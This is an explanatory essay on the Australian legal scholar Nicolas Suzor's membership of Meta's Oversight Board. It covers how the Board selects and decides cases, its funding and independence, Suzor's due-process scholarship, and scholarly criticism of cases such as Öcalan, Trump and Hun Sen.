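# Nicolas Suzor's role and public views as a member of Meta's Oversight Board

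## How the Oversight Board works and how Suzor came to join it

Nicolas Suzor is an Australian legal scholar, a professor at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), and a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, created and funds the Board. The Board reviews a small number of the company's content moderation decisions (which posts and accounts to leave up, remove, label or restrict). It also advises Meta on the policies behind those decisions, especially the Community Standards, the company's published rules on what users may post.

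Until 2020, Facebook, as Meta was then called, had the final say over its own moderation decisions. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, proposed that the company set up something like a court for disputes over speech, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved the idea in November 2018. The company wanted a fairer appeals process, an outside check and more openness about its reasons. The Oversight Board's stated purpose, in the current version of its founding charter (Oversight Board, 2023), is to protect free expression by making independent decisions on important pieces of content and advising Meta on its content policies.

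Facebook named the Board's first 20 members, including Suzor, on 6 May 2020, and *Factbox* (Culliford, 2020) introduced each of them for Reuters. Suzor took bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at QUT, belongs to its Digital Media Research Centre, and studies how social networks govern their users and how law might regulate automated systems. Suzor's 2019 book *Lawless* is about the hidden rules of platforms. Suzor argued for due process (known rules, notice, reasons and an independent appeal) before the Board existed. The Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* page lists fellow members including the Yemeni Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman, the former *Guardian* editor Alan Rusbridger and András Sajó, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights.

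### A case from appeal to decision

Most cases begin with a user whose post Meta has removed, or who has reported someone else's post that Meta has left up. The user must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then has 15 days to appeal to the Board under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025). The user needs an active account and a reference number, which Meta issues only for content the Board may review. The user can also submit a written statement explaining why Meta's decision was wrong. Meta can refer cases too, and is supposed to send those that are "significant and difficult", but the Board can decline them.

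The Board takes very few of the cases that reach it. Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024), staff draw up a shortlist and a rotating committee of members chooses from it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by simple majority. The committee looks for cases likely to guide later decisions and policies, so a user with a sound complaint about an ordinary post may well not be heard. Selection can take up to 90 days from the appeal or referral.

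Staff then assign the case to a panel of five members, chosen at random from those available, except that at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. The Board publishes a description of the case and invites public comments. According to an early background paper by the Board, people have two weeks to comment.

The panel works from a file containing the user's statement, the history of the case and Meta's explanation of its decision. It can also consult outside experts and ask Meta further questions. The panel depends on Meta for much of its evidence, but Meta may decline to answer if it judges the information unnecessary, technically infeasible to provide, legally privileged, or too risky to release for reasons such as privacy or safety.

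The five panelists review Meta's decision against the company's own policies and values, and against international human rights norms, meaning the treaty standards on expression and other rights. They deliberate in private. All five must vote, and a majority decides the case. Every member of the Board can then comment on the draft, and a majority of the full Board can send the case to a new panel. If the text might expose someone's personal data, Meta's lawyers have about three days to review it, but they may only make changes that protect that data. The Board aims to publish its decision within 90 days of announcing the case.

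The Board has two shorter processes. Meta can ask for an expedited review, which takes at most 30 days, when a post could have urgent consequences offline. Under the original bylaws the Board could not refuse such a request, as Lawfare noted at the time, but now the co-chairs decide whether to accept it. The Board can also issue a summary decision when Meta concedes its mistake after the Board has shown interest in a case.

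### What binds Meta and what does not

A published decision usually has two parts. The first is a binding ruling that a specific piece of content must stay up or come down. Meta has agreed to carry out these rulings within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a parallel context and treat them the same way, if it has the technical and operational capacity. The second part is the Board's recommendations on wider policy or practice, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject. The same applies to policy advisory opinions, which Meta can request without a case.

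One of the Board's first five decisions, from January 2021, included both a ruling on a post and a policy recommendation. A woman in Brazil had posted photographs on Instagram showing symptoms of breast cancer, with Portuguese text that Facebook's automated system failed to recognize. Facebook removed the post, later restored it, and asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that nothing remained to decide. The Board went ahead and ruled that the removal had been wrong, although the post was already back up. It also recommended that Facebook tell users when automation had been involved in moderating their posts. That recommendation could have affected far more people than the ruling did, but Facebook did not have to follow it.

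The Board had issued more than 200 binding rulings by May 2026, according to an Engadget count cited by Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. The Board and Meta publish different totals for recommendations. The running tally on the Board's home page (Oversight Board, 2024) stood at "250+" in September 2026, with 60% implemented or in progress. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 by December 2025.

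The exclusions are long. Under the bylaws the Board cannot review:

- anything on WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram Direct or Oculus, Meta's virtual reality service;
- marketplace listings, fundraisers, Facebook Dating, private messages and spam;
- decisions about intellectual property, or decisions Meta took because the law required them;
- posts that are unlawful somewhere relevant, where a ruling to allow them could bring criminal liability or government action against Meta or the Board.

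Advertisements, groups, pages, profiles and events are listed as things users may be able to appeal "in the future". Feed ranking, the automated ordering that determines which posts people see, is not on any list. The charter limits the Board's powers to requesting information, interpreting content policies, having content allowed or removed, upholding or reversing designations such as warning screens, and explaining its decisions, and none of these powers covers ranking.

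The Board's remit has still expanded somewhat. At first it reviewed posts that Meta had removed. In April 2021 it began to review posts that Meta had left up, and in 2024 it added Threads. In June 2026 it issued its first ruling on permanently disabled accounts, as MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reported.

### Members, trustees and money

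Facebook was directly involved in choosing Suzor. According to its *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020), the company picked the four co-chairs and then selected the other 16 members with them. Facebook planned to keep choosing members jointly until the Board had 40, after which the Board would choose alone. The company was still involved two years later, when Harris (2022), a Meta vice-president, wrote in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board* that "together with the board we selected" three more. A committee of Board members now selects candidates, who need a majority vote of the Board and then formal appointment by the trustees, described below. The charter allows 11 to 40 members, and the Board has about 20 today, roughly as many as it had at the start.

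Members serve three-year terms, up to a limit of nine years. Renewal is nearly automatic for members who have done the work their contract requires. Suzor was still a member in July 2026 and helped lead a study of AI models that the Board published that month. If Suzor's terms ran from the announcement in May 2020, the current term is the third and last, and would end in May 2029.

Meta cannot dismiss a member, and the trustees can do so only for a breach of the code of conduct, never because of a content decision. This protects members, but parts of the code are vague. For example, a member can be disqualified over any matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", and the trustees decide what qualifies.

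Those trustees run the trust that stands between Meta and the Board. Meta pays money into the trust and cannot take it back. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and pays the members, whose pay must not depend on their decisions. The trustees approve the budget and have no say in cases, but Meta appoints them. The six individual trustees listed on the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* page include Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. Neither has the profile of someone chosen for loyalty to the company.

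Future funding is less secure, because an irrevocable grant protects only what Meta has already paid. When the trust needs more, the trustees have to ask Meta, which decides after reading the trust's reports on how effectively the Board is operating. The Board also cannot change the charter, or the bylaws on case review, without Meta's consent.

When it launched in 2020, the Board described its $130 million trust fund as "completely independent of Facebook" in a press release carried by TechAfrica News (2020). Meta committed another $150 million in 2022, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In April 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that, according to unnamed sources, Meta had cut the Board's funding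 significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it altogether after that. The same sources said that Meta was referring fewer cases to the Board.

On 28 May 2026 the Board announced more funding from Meta. Co-chair Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure operations through 2028. Rooprai and Singh, for Reuters, put the sum at $13 million, less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate. Some of the money for 2028 had not yet arrived, according to the Engadget report that Tolomia relayed, and Meta and the Board were still discussing what the Board should become. Members had hoped to offer their services to AI companies, but Meta had not moved forward with the changes to the Board's legal documents that this would require. No public commitment extends past 2028, so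 the funding could run out before Suzor's last term ends.

### Why no ruling can be traced to Suzor

Under the bylaws, the Board withholds panel members' names from published decisions for their safety, and it generally does not reveal who sat out either. Members must keep deliberations confidential and may comment on decisions only through joint statements. If the panel splits, the decision includes the minority's view without naming the members who hold it.

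Nobody outside the Board can therefore attribute a ruling, a dissent or a recommendation to Suzor. Guessing is unreliable, because with about 20 members and five seats on a panel, any one member should sit on about a quarter of standard cases. Suzor is more likely to sit on a case about a post from Australia, because one seat goes to a member from the post's region. But the Board counts Asia Pacific and Oceania as a single region, which Suzor shares with at least two others, Endy Bayuni of Indonesia and Katherine Chen of Taiwan. Suzor will also have had the chance to comment on the drafts of standard cases that other panels decided, but any such comments are confidential too.

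Statements and writing under Suzor's own name are the only direct evidence of Suzor's views. That evidence is incomplete because members must refer media requests about their service to the Board's director, who applies a common communications policy. Suzor can publicly explain and defend the institution and criticise Meta, but is not free to disclose how a particular panel reached its result or to say "I voted against this one".

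## Suzor's case for due process on platforms and view of the Board's purpose

Suzor had been writing about the power of platforms for a decade before he joined the Board and became subject to its confidentiality rules. Suzor's *Publications* lists a 2010 article on the rule of law in virtual communities and a 2013 case study of consent and legitimacy in EVE Online, a multiplayer game. He argues that platforms govern people, that the law leaves them almost unlimited discretion over how they do it, and that they therefore owe their users some of the protections people expect from a legal system.

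### Why Suzor calls platforms lawless

Suzor begins *Lawless* with the neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer. In August 2017 a man at a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, drove a car into a crowd and killed a counterprotester, Heather Heyer, and the site celebrated her death. GoDaddy, which managed the site's domain name, dropped it. The site moved its domain name to Google, which dropped it within hours. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks meant to knock them offline, also cancelled its contracts with the site, and the site retreated to a part of the internet reachable only with special browsers. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that the decision was arbitrary, that he had woken up "in a bad mood", and that nobody should have that power.

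Suzor agrees with Prince about the power. He has no sympathy for the site, and he accepts that cutting off infrastructure is sometimes the only way to act against such sites, since they can easily move to a country where their content is legal. But he objects to the process. "The crux of the issue is not really about speech but due process," he writes. One executive made the decision on a whim, under terms that allowed Cloudflare to drop any customer at its sole discretion.

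Facebook has detailed rules and thousands of decisions to make under them, so it rarely acts as Prince did. But it still governs people in Suzor's sense of the word. In an extract from the book on his website, Suzor says companies govern through design choices that shape what is possible, algorithms that sort what is visible and policies that control what is permitted. They have no police or armies, and he does not think they should have to meet the standards set for governments.

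The law does little to restrain this power. In the United States, federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post and for their moderation decisions. The First Amendment only stops the government from interfering with speech, so users cannot invoke it against Facebook, although the company can invoke it to defend its own choices. Courts are too slow and expensive to handle disputes over user content on this scale, so governments and campaigners increasingly press the companies to enforce the law themselves. Suzor considers this cheap and efficient, but thinks it always sacrifices due process.

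That leaves the contract between platform and user. In the conference paper *The Responsibilities of Platforms*, Suzor (2016) examined the terms of service of 15 of the largest English-language social media platforms to see how far they protected users' interest in due process. All 15 gave the owner broad, unfettered discretion. Suzor compares these documents to constitutions, which also grant powers but, unlike terms of service, limit them. The review covered only what the contracts allow, so a company with absolute discretion could still apply its rules carefully, but its users would have no right to insist on it.

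One objection to Suzor's case is that users agreed to the terms and can leave. He grants that if platforms were just services in a competitive market, their actions would almost certainly be legitimate, but he thinks this justification has weakened as people have come to see how much influence the companies have. His evidence is the growing pressure on them from the public, the media and governments. That pressure shows widespread dissatisfaction, though people can be dissatisfied with a company's decisions and still accept its right to make them.

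### The tests and the remedy

In the 2016 paper, Suzor proposes judging platforms by the principles of the rule of law. He asks how far users accept the rules, can know in advance what they require, are all subject to the same ones, and get a fair hearing. These tests are mostly about procedure. Suzor argues that every society benefits from restraints on arbitrary power, whatever else its members disagree about, which makes the tests easier to apply to a company with users in nearly every country. Two years later he published a full article on the theme, *Digital Constitutionalism*.

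Suzor uses the term "digital constitutionalism" for the project of applying constitutional values, such as limits on arbitrary power, to private companies as well as states. In *Lawless*, he argues that people must first work out what limits they want and then build enough social pressure to make companies adopt them, because rulers seldom give up power voluntarily. He considers human rights probably the most powerful tool for this, since they are values that companies and governments have already agreed to promote, but he concedes that they are not self-enforcing.

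In *Lawless*, Suzor advises platforms to explain their decisions better, hire human rights lawyers and give them real authority, involve users and outside experts, and experiment with independent review and appeals. He also wanted new institutions that could hold companies to account where legal systems were too cumbersome, and wrote that "we will have to invent them". The Board resembles what he asked for, with the large difference that Meta, the company it reviews, created it. Suzor had allowed for something like this in his *New book* announcement (2019), which described the book's second half as a vision of companies placing constitutional limits on themselves, alongside institutions able to hold them to those limits.

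### What users were not told

Suzor and three colleagues studied how platforms treat people in practice in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, Myers West et al., 2019). They analysed 380 reports from people whose posts or accounts a platform had removed or suspended. The users had sent these reports between November 2015 and August 2017 to Onlinecensorship.org, an advocacy project that collects such complaints. Most of the reports concerned Facebook, Instagram or Twitter.

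In 108 of the reports, more than a quarter, the user was unsure which content had triggered the decision. Only 190 users, half the total, were confident they understood what the platform had done. Facebook suspended one Australian's page, which had many contributors, over a single "malicious or misleading" post. The owner offered to delete the post, but Facebook still would not say which one it was.

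More than half of the people (214) offered their own explanations of the platform's motives, and 96 suspected political bias. People said the targets included conservatives, Bernie Sanders supporters, opponents of vaccination and vegans. One user who had been promoting a conspiracy theory took a suspension as proof that the theory was true.

These users chose to complain, and Suzor and colleagues note that they were probably more aggrieved than most. Two of the researchers had also helped to develop the website. The figures therefore cannot show how often platforms leave users confused, but they show what kinds of confusion arise and how easily some of it could be avoided. A moderator always assesses a particular post or set of posts, so the platform could presumably link to it in the notice. The study gives more reason for hope on this point than *Lawless* does, because better notices would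 reduce the platform's efficiency only slightly.

The researchers thought notices were not enough and also wanted platforms to give outsiders detailed data on individual decisions, because totals of posts removed don't show whether the removals were right. They warned that a company could publish such totals for show, to fend off regulation.

Early findings from the study fed into a set of demands that Suzor helped to write. Raicu, Suzor and colleagues (2018), in *Santa Clara Principles 1.0*, set out minimum standards for companies that moderate content. The authors were four advocacy organisations and four academics, who published the document in May 2018 after a workshop in California that February. It has three parts:

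- **Numbers.** Companies should regularly publish how many posts and accounts people or systems flagged and how many the company removed or suspended, broken down by the rule violated, the format, the source of the flag and the location.
- **Notice.** A user should learn which content the company removed, which specific rule it broke, how the company detected it and how to appeal. If a government flagged the content, the notice should disclose this unless the law forbids it.
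- **Appeal.** Someone who had no part in the first decision should review it, consider any new information from the user and give reasons for the result.

The Santa Clara Principles added that independent external review might be important "in the long term". Zuckerberg approved the plan for the Board six months later. Facebook and Instagram eventually endorsed the Principles, as did ten other platforms, but according to the Santa Clara Principles coalition, very few companies have fully met them.

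### Why Suzor joined and what he thinks the Board is for

Suzor had been critical of Facebook and had raised concerns about the Board when the company first announced it, Geist (2020) noted in *Welcome Development or Waste of Time?*, introducing a podcast interview recorded within weeks of Suzor's appointment. The Australian Digital Alliance recalled that at a copyright forum earlier that year, Suzor had called for "fair, accountable and participatory means to make and enforce the rules" that affect people's lives.

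In Times Higher Education's *Scholars overseeing Facebook* (March 2021), Suzor explained why he joined the Board. He saw membership as a chance to apply his research after what he called "a decade of yelling at tech companies". He described the Board as a "cool experiment" that might not work, and wanted to see how far he could push Facebook to bring its governance into line with human rights. He said he was more pragmatic than academics who think Facebook's business model makes it impossible to reform, and that improvements could still have a dramatic effect on people's rights and safety.

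Suzor illustrated the stakes with Myanmar, where military personnel had used Facebook to spread propaganda against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. He said the company had entered the country with no idea of the local context or of how to moderate speech there. According to his 2019 study, Facebook representatives had acknowledged that a lack of local knowledge also led the company to ban an insurgent group resisting the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, along with posts supporting it. When Suzor gave the example, it fell only partly within the Board's powers, because the Board was not yet reviewing posts that Facebook had left up. It began doing so the following month. The Board also takes weeks or months to decide cases, which is far too slow to stop a surge of propaganda. It could at most recommend that the company prepare better for a similar crisis.

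Suzor rejected the popular description of the Board as Facebook's "Supreme Court", preferring to call it an adjudicatory body and the last avenue of appeal for the platform's users. He told Times Higher Education that the court metaphor distracts from the fact that Facebook is a private company, and he did not want to suggest that the Board replaced "real public oversight, legislation and content standards". He saw the Board as doing the parts of regulation that governments cannot do, because they "can't legislate everything, and they can't adjudicate". The claim about adjudication is too strong, since courts regularly adjudicate disputes about speech. *Lawless* makes the better argument that courts cannot do it cheaply or quickly enough. The Board hears so few cases that it has not solved that problem either.

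Suzor also acknowledged "gaps in our demographics and life experience, subject matter expertise" among the Board's members. Nearly all the academics were lawyers. He said the Board was starting to recruit another 20 people, but it never grew to that size.

The Oversight Board (2026) now says it holds Meta accountable for protecting freedom of expression and other human rights. Suzor similarly writes in *Biography* that members aim to hold Facebook to account and that the company "has no ongoing power to interfere" with the Board's operation. The latter claim is fair for individual cases, but it leaves out Meta's power to appoint trustees and decide future funding. Suzor also says there that his membership will not compromise his scholarship or his willingness to speak out about technology companies. He discloses consulting work for Facebook and Google, for which he accepted travel expenses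 but no fee.

### From theory to a recommendation

One of the Board's early cases closely matches Suzor's academic concerns. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) who has been imprisoned on a Turkish island since 1999. The user urged people to discuss ending Öcalan's solitary confinement. Facebook, which lists Öcalan and the PKK as dangerous, removed the post as a call to support them. It told the user that it could not review an appeal because of the pandemic, though a second moderator reviewed the post and upheld the removal.

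The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* decision, published that July, describes a mistake Facebook discovered when it had to explain itself to the Board. In 2017 the company had written guidance allowing users to discuss the prison conditions of people on its list, partly because of concern about Öcalan, but in 2018 it failed to transfer the guidance to a new review system. For three years moderators removed posts without applying this exception, which Facebook had never made public. The company said it could not determine how many posts this had affected. It restored the post in this case in April 2021, after the Board had selected the case.

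The Board ruled that the removal would have been wrong even without the lost guidance, and noted that public rules "empower" users to point out Facebook's mistakes. Nobody outside the company could have complained that it was ignoring the exception, because they didn't know the exception existed. The predictable rules Suzor calls for therefore have practical value for the platform as well as its users.

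One of the Board's 12 recommendations was that Facebook notify users whenever it removes their content and state whether the reason was a breach of the Community Standards, a government request or a government's claim that the post broke national law. This is very close to the notice section of the Santa Clara Principles. In *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK* (2021), Meta promised to implement the recommendation fully and said that its work on disclosing government requests followed best practices laid out by efforts such as the Principles.

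Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) reports the results. In the first three months of 2024, Meta notified users of about 81% of eligible removals on Facebook and 79% on Instagram. A year later the figures were 90% and 95%. The number of Facebook removals that users were not told about fell from roughly 200 million to under 80 million, though total removals also fell. Meta attributes the improvement partly to the Board and partly to legal requirements. The figures exclude categories such as spam, for which Meta may not send notices.

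The rates do not measure whether users who received a notice understood what they had done wrong. Meta has also not fully carried out the part of the recommendation about governments. It now gives more detail when it restricts a post because a government says the post breaks local law, and nearly all the affected users receive a notice. But when a government reports a post and Meta removes it under its own Community Standards, the user may not learn that a government was involved. Meta said in 2021 that it could not yet distinguish such reports from others in its notices, and its 2025 data still did not separate them. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta was still tracking its work on a related recommendation to publish how many such requests it receives.

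In the Öcalan case, the Board asked for the kind of reform Suzor had proposed before he joined it, but this does not show that he wrote or even proposed the recommendation. Panels are anonymous, and others shared the idea. The Principles had seven other authors, courts have long treated giving reasons as a safeguard against arbitrary decisions, and the panel drew on United Nations standards, including the right to a remedy. The Board had also made a similar recommendation in the breast cancer case in January 2021, when it asked Facebook to tell users which specific rule they had broken. An undated Oversight Board tracking table lists that earlier recommendation as only partly implemented.

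### How the Board does on Suzor's own tests

The Board does best on fairness, at least for the people whose cases it hears. They can submit a written statement, the panel had no part in Meta's original decision, and the published ruling gives full reasons. This meets the appeal standard in the Santa Clara Principles and also provides the external review that the Principles left as a long-term goal.

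The Board also makes Meta's rules more predictable by explaining in public how they apply and by exposing hidden ones, as it did in the Öcalan case. It can do less about equality, because it selects cases for their wider importance and leaves nearly everyone else with Meta's internal appeals. Two users with equally good complaints may therefore get very different treatment. Recommendations like the one on notices do more for equal treatment. The Board has no authority over the algorithms that rank posts, although Suzor counts these among the main ways platforms govern.

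The Board cannot meet the test of consent by working harder. Users did not elect its members or approve its charter, and Meta took part in choosing everyone on the original Board. Users can submit public comments, but the Board does not have to follow them. Suzor finds Facebook's terms inadequate, so users' acceptance of them would not meet the test either. In *Lawless*, he defines consent more loosely than a vote, as a common acceptance that those who exert power over people have the right to govern them. The Board might eventually earn that kind of acceptance for its own rulings, but Meta would still write the rules for its users.

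## Whether the Board can hold Meta to account

### The parts of Meta the Board cannot reach

Julie Cohen, a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University, called the Board "accountability theatre" in the same Times Higher Education article in which Suzor explained why he had joined. Cohen said that Facebook profiles its users' behaviour and that its algorithms promote the posts people are most likely to react to and share, so outrageous material often does best. The Board can order Facebook to remove an inflammatory post, but it cannot make binding rulings on the profiling or algorithms, so it has no control over how many people are shown the post before then.

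Some academics go further and argue that Facebook is impossible to reform because of its algorithms and advertising business. If they are right, better decisions about individual posts would not address the main source of harm. Calling the Board "theatre" also implies that it makes people think someone is dealing with the problem.

Suzor said "I get that" in response to the argument that Facebook cannot be reformed, but he argued that partial improvements can still do a great deal for people's rights and safety. He acknowledged that the Board "isn't the whole solution". He and Cohen largely agree about what the Board cannot do, but they disagree about whether what it can do is worthwhile.

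The record supports Suzor up to a point. The improved notices to users reach far more people than any ruling on a single post, and the Board's remit has grown. In June 2026, the Board reviewed a permanent account ban for the first time and raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

Other gains are slow, even on basic procedure. The Board has recommended that Meta stop letting human reviewers judge appeals against their own decisions. The Santa Clara Principles included the same safeguard in 2018. Meta first responded to the Board in January 2026, and five months later its table of responses, *Oversight Board recommendations*, still listed the company as assessing whether the change was feasible.

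The Board has also tried to learn about the algorithms indirectly. In *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* (2023), the law professors Laurence Helfer and Molly Land note that it has pressed Meta for information about them, but that Meta has rejected some requests and appears to decide for itself what information the Board reasonably needs. Cohen's objection about scope therefore still holds.

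### Scholars as cover

Nine of the Board's 20 members in early 2021 were academics. Asked why there were so many, Cohen told Times Higher Education that it was "objectivity washing, or fairness washing, or credential washing". Laurence Tribe, a Harvard constitutional scholar, said Facebook was using the Board to generate "a patina of legitimacy" that neither its membership nor its function could justify. He thought the scholars were there to make the Board seem objective, disinterested and well informed, when it was none of those things. Tribe belonged to the "Real Facebook Oversight Board", a group that prominent critics of the company set up in protest.

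The charge applies to Suzor, but the article quotes no reply from him. He has promised elsewhere that membership will not compromise his scholarship, which addresses a different concern, that Meta might influence Board members. Meta could benefit from their reputations without influencing them, and honest, independent scholars would lend the company more credibility than compliant ones.

Tribe's description of the Board was too harsh. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who is otherwise very critical of the Board, concludes that it has achieved meaningful independence from Meta. But there is evidence that Meta gets some of the credit Cohen and Tribe had in mind. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), Douek notes that Israel's Supreme Court cited the Board in a 2021 judgment as an example of the due process Meta offers its users. Very few users get a hearing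 before the Board. In March 2026, Turner wrote on Meta's behalf that regulators and policymakers were increasingly looking to the Board as a model.

Cohen thought Facebook's real aim was to avoid regulation. She said the Board cost the company "not very much money", while the potential return was large. Suzor answered this criticism by claiming that the Board does the parts of regulation that governments cannot, including adjudication.

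The European Union has since tested that claim. Its Digital Services Act, which came into force in November 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to handle users' complaints internally and lets users take disputes to outside bodies that member states certify. The Board did not prevent this law. Suzor's argument also overlooked that governments can provide for disputes over posts to be decided without sending them all to court, as this law does.

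Platforms in the United States still have broad immunity for their moderation decisions. That is consistent with Cohen's theory, but the immunity is much older than the Board, and nothing here shows that the Board has helped to preserve it. Meta's reported cuts to the Board's funding in 2026 also suggest that the company now values whatever protection the Board provides less than it once did.

### Independence without much power

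Douek thinks early critics who called the Board a "folly" and "toothless" underestimated it. The Board has pushed against the narrow remit Meta gave it, exposed systems that outsiders could not otherwise see, and won reforms that campaigners had sought for years. Yet its rulings have no legal force of their own and matter only as long as Meta agrees to follow them.

Douek's main criticisms are of how the Board has used its independence. Human rights law developed mainly to restrain governments, and someone has to work out how it should apply to a company that moderates millions of posts. The Board has the experts, money and cases to do this, but Douek thinks its reasoning has been shallow, which makes its decisions hard to predict. The Board tracks whether Meta adopts its recommendations but not whether they improve people's lives. In the hardest cases, it has too often avoided giving a final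 answer.

Douek attributes these failures to the Board's incentives. The Board started with little public trust and has gained acceptance by following proper procedures and staying as uncontroversial as it can. Journalists now report its decisions much as they report court rulings, and legal databases include them. Douek concludes that this kind of legitimacy is a poor measure of success.

Douek's argument also challenges Suzor's academic work. His tests for platforms mostly concern procedure, and a body could publish careful reasons and hear everyone fairly while avoiding the most important questions. His notion of consent as common acceptance is vulnerable too, because Douek describes an institution that gained acceptance without resolving those questions. Suzor's 2021 comments predate her article and do not address this argument.

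Heidi Chu wrote *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (2026) as a law student at Georgetown, with guidance from Cohen. Chu prefers the EU's dispute bodies to the Board, arguing that the Board applies human rights law inconsistently, offers users too little redress and has too many ties to Meta. The EU bodies must meet certification requirements that no platform controls. Chu still thinks they should copy the Board by publishing decisions, working with civil society and recommending policy changes.

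Certification gives the EU bodies an advantage, since Meta helped write the Board's rules and appoints its trustees. But the gap is smaller than Chu's conclusion suggests, because the EU bodies cannot impose a binding settlement on a platform, whereas Meta has promised to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. A user with an ordinary complaint is still more likely to get a hearing from an EU body, because the Board selects only a few cases.

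Helfer and Land offer the most favourable account. They think critics are wrong to compare the Board with domestic courts, because it is more like an international human rights tribunal. Those tribunals also face far more complaints than they can hear and depend on the continued support of the governments they judge. The tribunals do more good by developing the law and pressing governments to change their practices than by correcting individual errors. Helfer and Land therefore see the Board's narrow binding powers as a strength, because a body that can order little is less likely to provoke resistance and can expand its authority gradually.

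The charter's history partly supports this account. The first draft referred only to Meta's own rules and values. During the consultations that followed, advocates called for human rights law to guide the Board, and the final version included norms protecting free expression. Suzor had recommended this kind of outside pressure in *Lawless*.

The comparison has a weak point, however, because Meta is the only company whose decisions the Board reviews and the only one that funds it. A human rights court usually answers to many governments, so a single government that dislikes its judgments cannot easily close it. Helfer and Land recognise that the Board's survival probably depends on Meta, and warn that the company might resist a more assertive Board or use it for whitewashing.

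### Trump and Hun Sen

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after his supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and two weeks later it said it would refer the case to the Board. In May the Board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend him but wrong to impose an "indeterminate and standardless penalty" (quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Experts talk Facebook Oversight Board, Trump suspension in Stanford Cyber Policy Center*). It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty.

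Board member John Samples defended this outcome in a PBS NewsHour interview by Sy, Norris and Buhre (2021). He said Facebook had applied a penalty that did not exist in its rules and now had to "go back and do the job right". He denied that the Board was avoiding the issue, and argued that the company should make the decision because it would have to answer for it to its users and society.

Samples was right about the rules, because an open-ended suspension that Facebook could lift whenever it liked was the sort of arbitrary use of power Suzor had spent years criticising. The argument about accountability is weaker, since Facebook had created the Board partly because people did not trust it to make such decisions alone. Facebook then suspended Trump for two years under new rules for public figures, and Meta let him return in early 2023. The Board had led the company to replace an arbitrary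 penalty with a defined one, but Meta still made the final decision about Trump's return.

The Board also recommended that Facebook examine whether the platform's design had contributed to the events of January. The Board could only advise on this point, which was closest to Cohen's concerns.

Two months before the ruling, Suzor told Times Higher Education that dangerous speech by political leaders was one of the issues that drew him to the Board. He said he could not comment on whether he would be involved in the Trump case.

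The Board was much more direct in the case of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. In January 2023 he streamed a speech on Facebook. He told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the legal system and "a bat", and spoke of sending gangsters to their homes. Meta's automated systems closed the first user reports without human review, and two reviewers later found no violation. Meta's policy experts then concluded that the speech broke the rules, but they left it up because they considered it newsworthy.

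The Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023) decision overturned that judgment on 29 June. The Board found that Hun Sen had plainly threatened violence, and it objected to giving a leader more leeway because his own repression had made his threats newsworthy. It ordered Meta to remove the video and called on the company to suspend his Facebook and Instagram accounts immediately for six months.

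Only the order to remove the video was binding. The video had been online for more than five months and had about 600,000 views, and Human Rights Watch had linked several attacks on opposition members to the speech. Removing it could do little about the views or the attacks. A suspension would have cut Hun Sen off from about 14 million Facebook followers just before a general election on 23 July. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend his accounts.

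Cambodia responded to the decision in July by barring the Board's 22 members, including Suzor, from entering the country. The members had taken a clear position on a hard question, contrary to the pattern Douek describes, but Meta did not follow their advice.

### The rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme, starting in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg said fact-checking had led to "too much censorship" and described the recent US election as a cultural tipping point (Watt, Riedlinger and Montaña-Niño, 2025, *Meta is abandoning fact checking*). Meta also relaxed its rules on hate speech.

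The Oversight Board at first welcomed Meta's revised approach to fact-checking. It then updated its statement to note that Meta had announced further changes that morning and to say it would review them. Hetzner (2025), in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech restrictions*, reported for Fortune that the decision had surprised the Board, and the update fits that account. Suzor sounded less welcoming than the Board, warning in *The Sydney Morning Herald* that cutting back fact-checking could heighten tensions on Meta's platforms.

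The Board cannot block a change to the Community Standards. It could only respond later, through recommendations. It asked Meta to assess how the new hate speech rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and people in "global majority" regions, a term for most of the world outside Europe and North America, with updates every six months and public reports on the results. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of these requests, and its table still listed the same response in June 2026.

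Meta did consult the Board about expanding Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, beyond the United States. The Board advised Meta not to introduce the notes in places where they could put people at risk until it had shown it could prevent this. In June 2026 Meta agreed to implement the advice in part. It had already made the larger decision to abandon fact-checking in the United States.

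These events are stronger evidence than the Trump case that the Board cannot hold Meta to account. Helfer and Land expected the Board to gain influence over Meta's policies gradually, but after almost four years of rulings, Meta could still rewrite some of its most important rules without the Board's agreement.

### How much advice Meta follows

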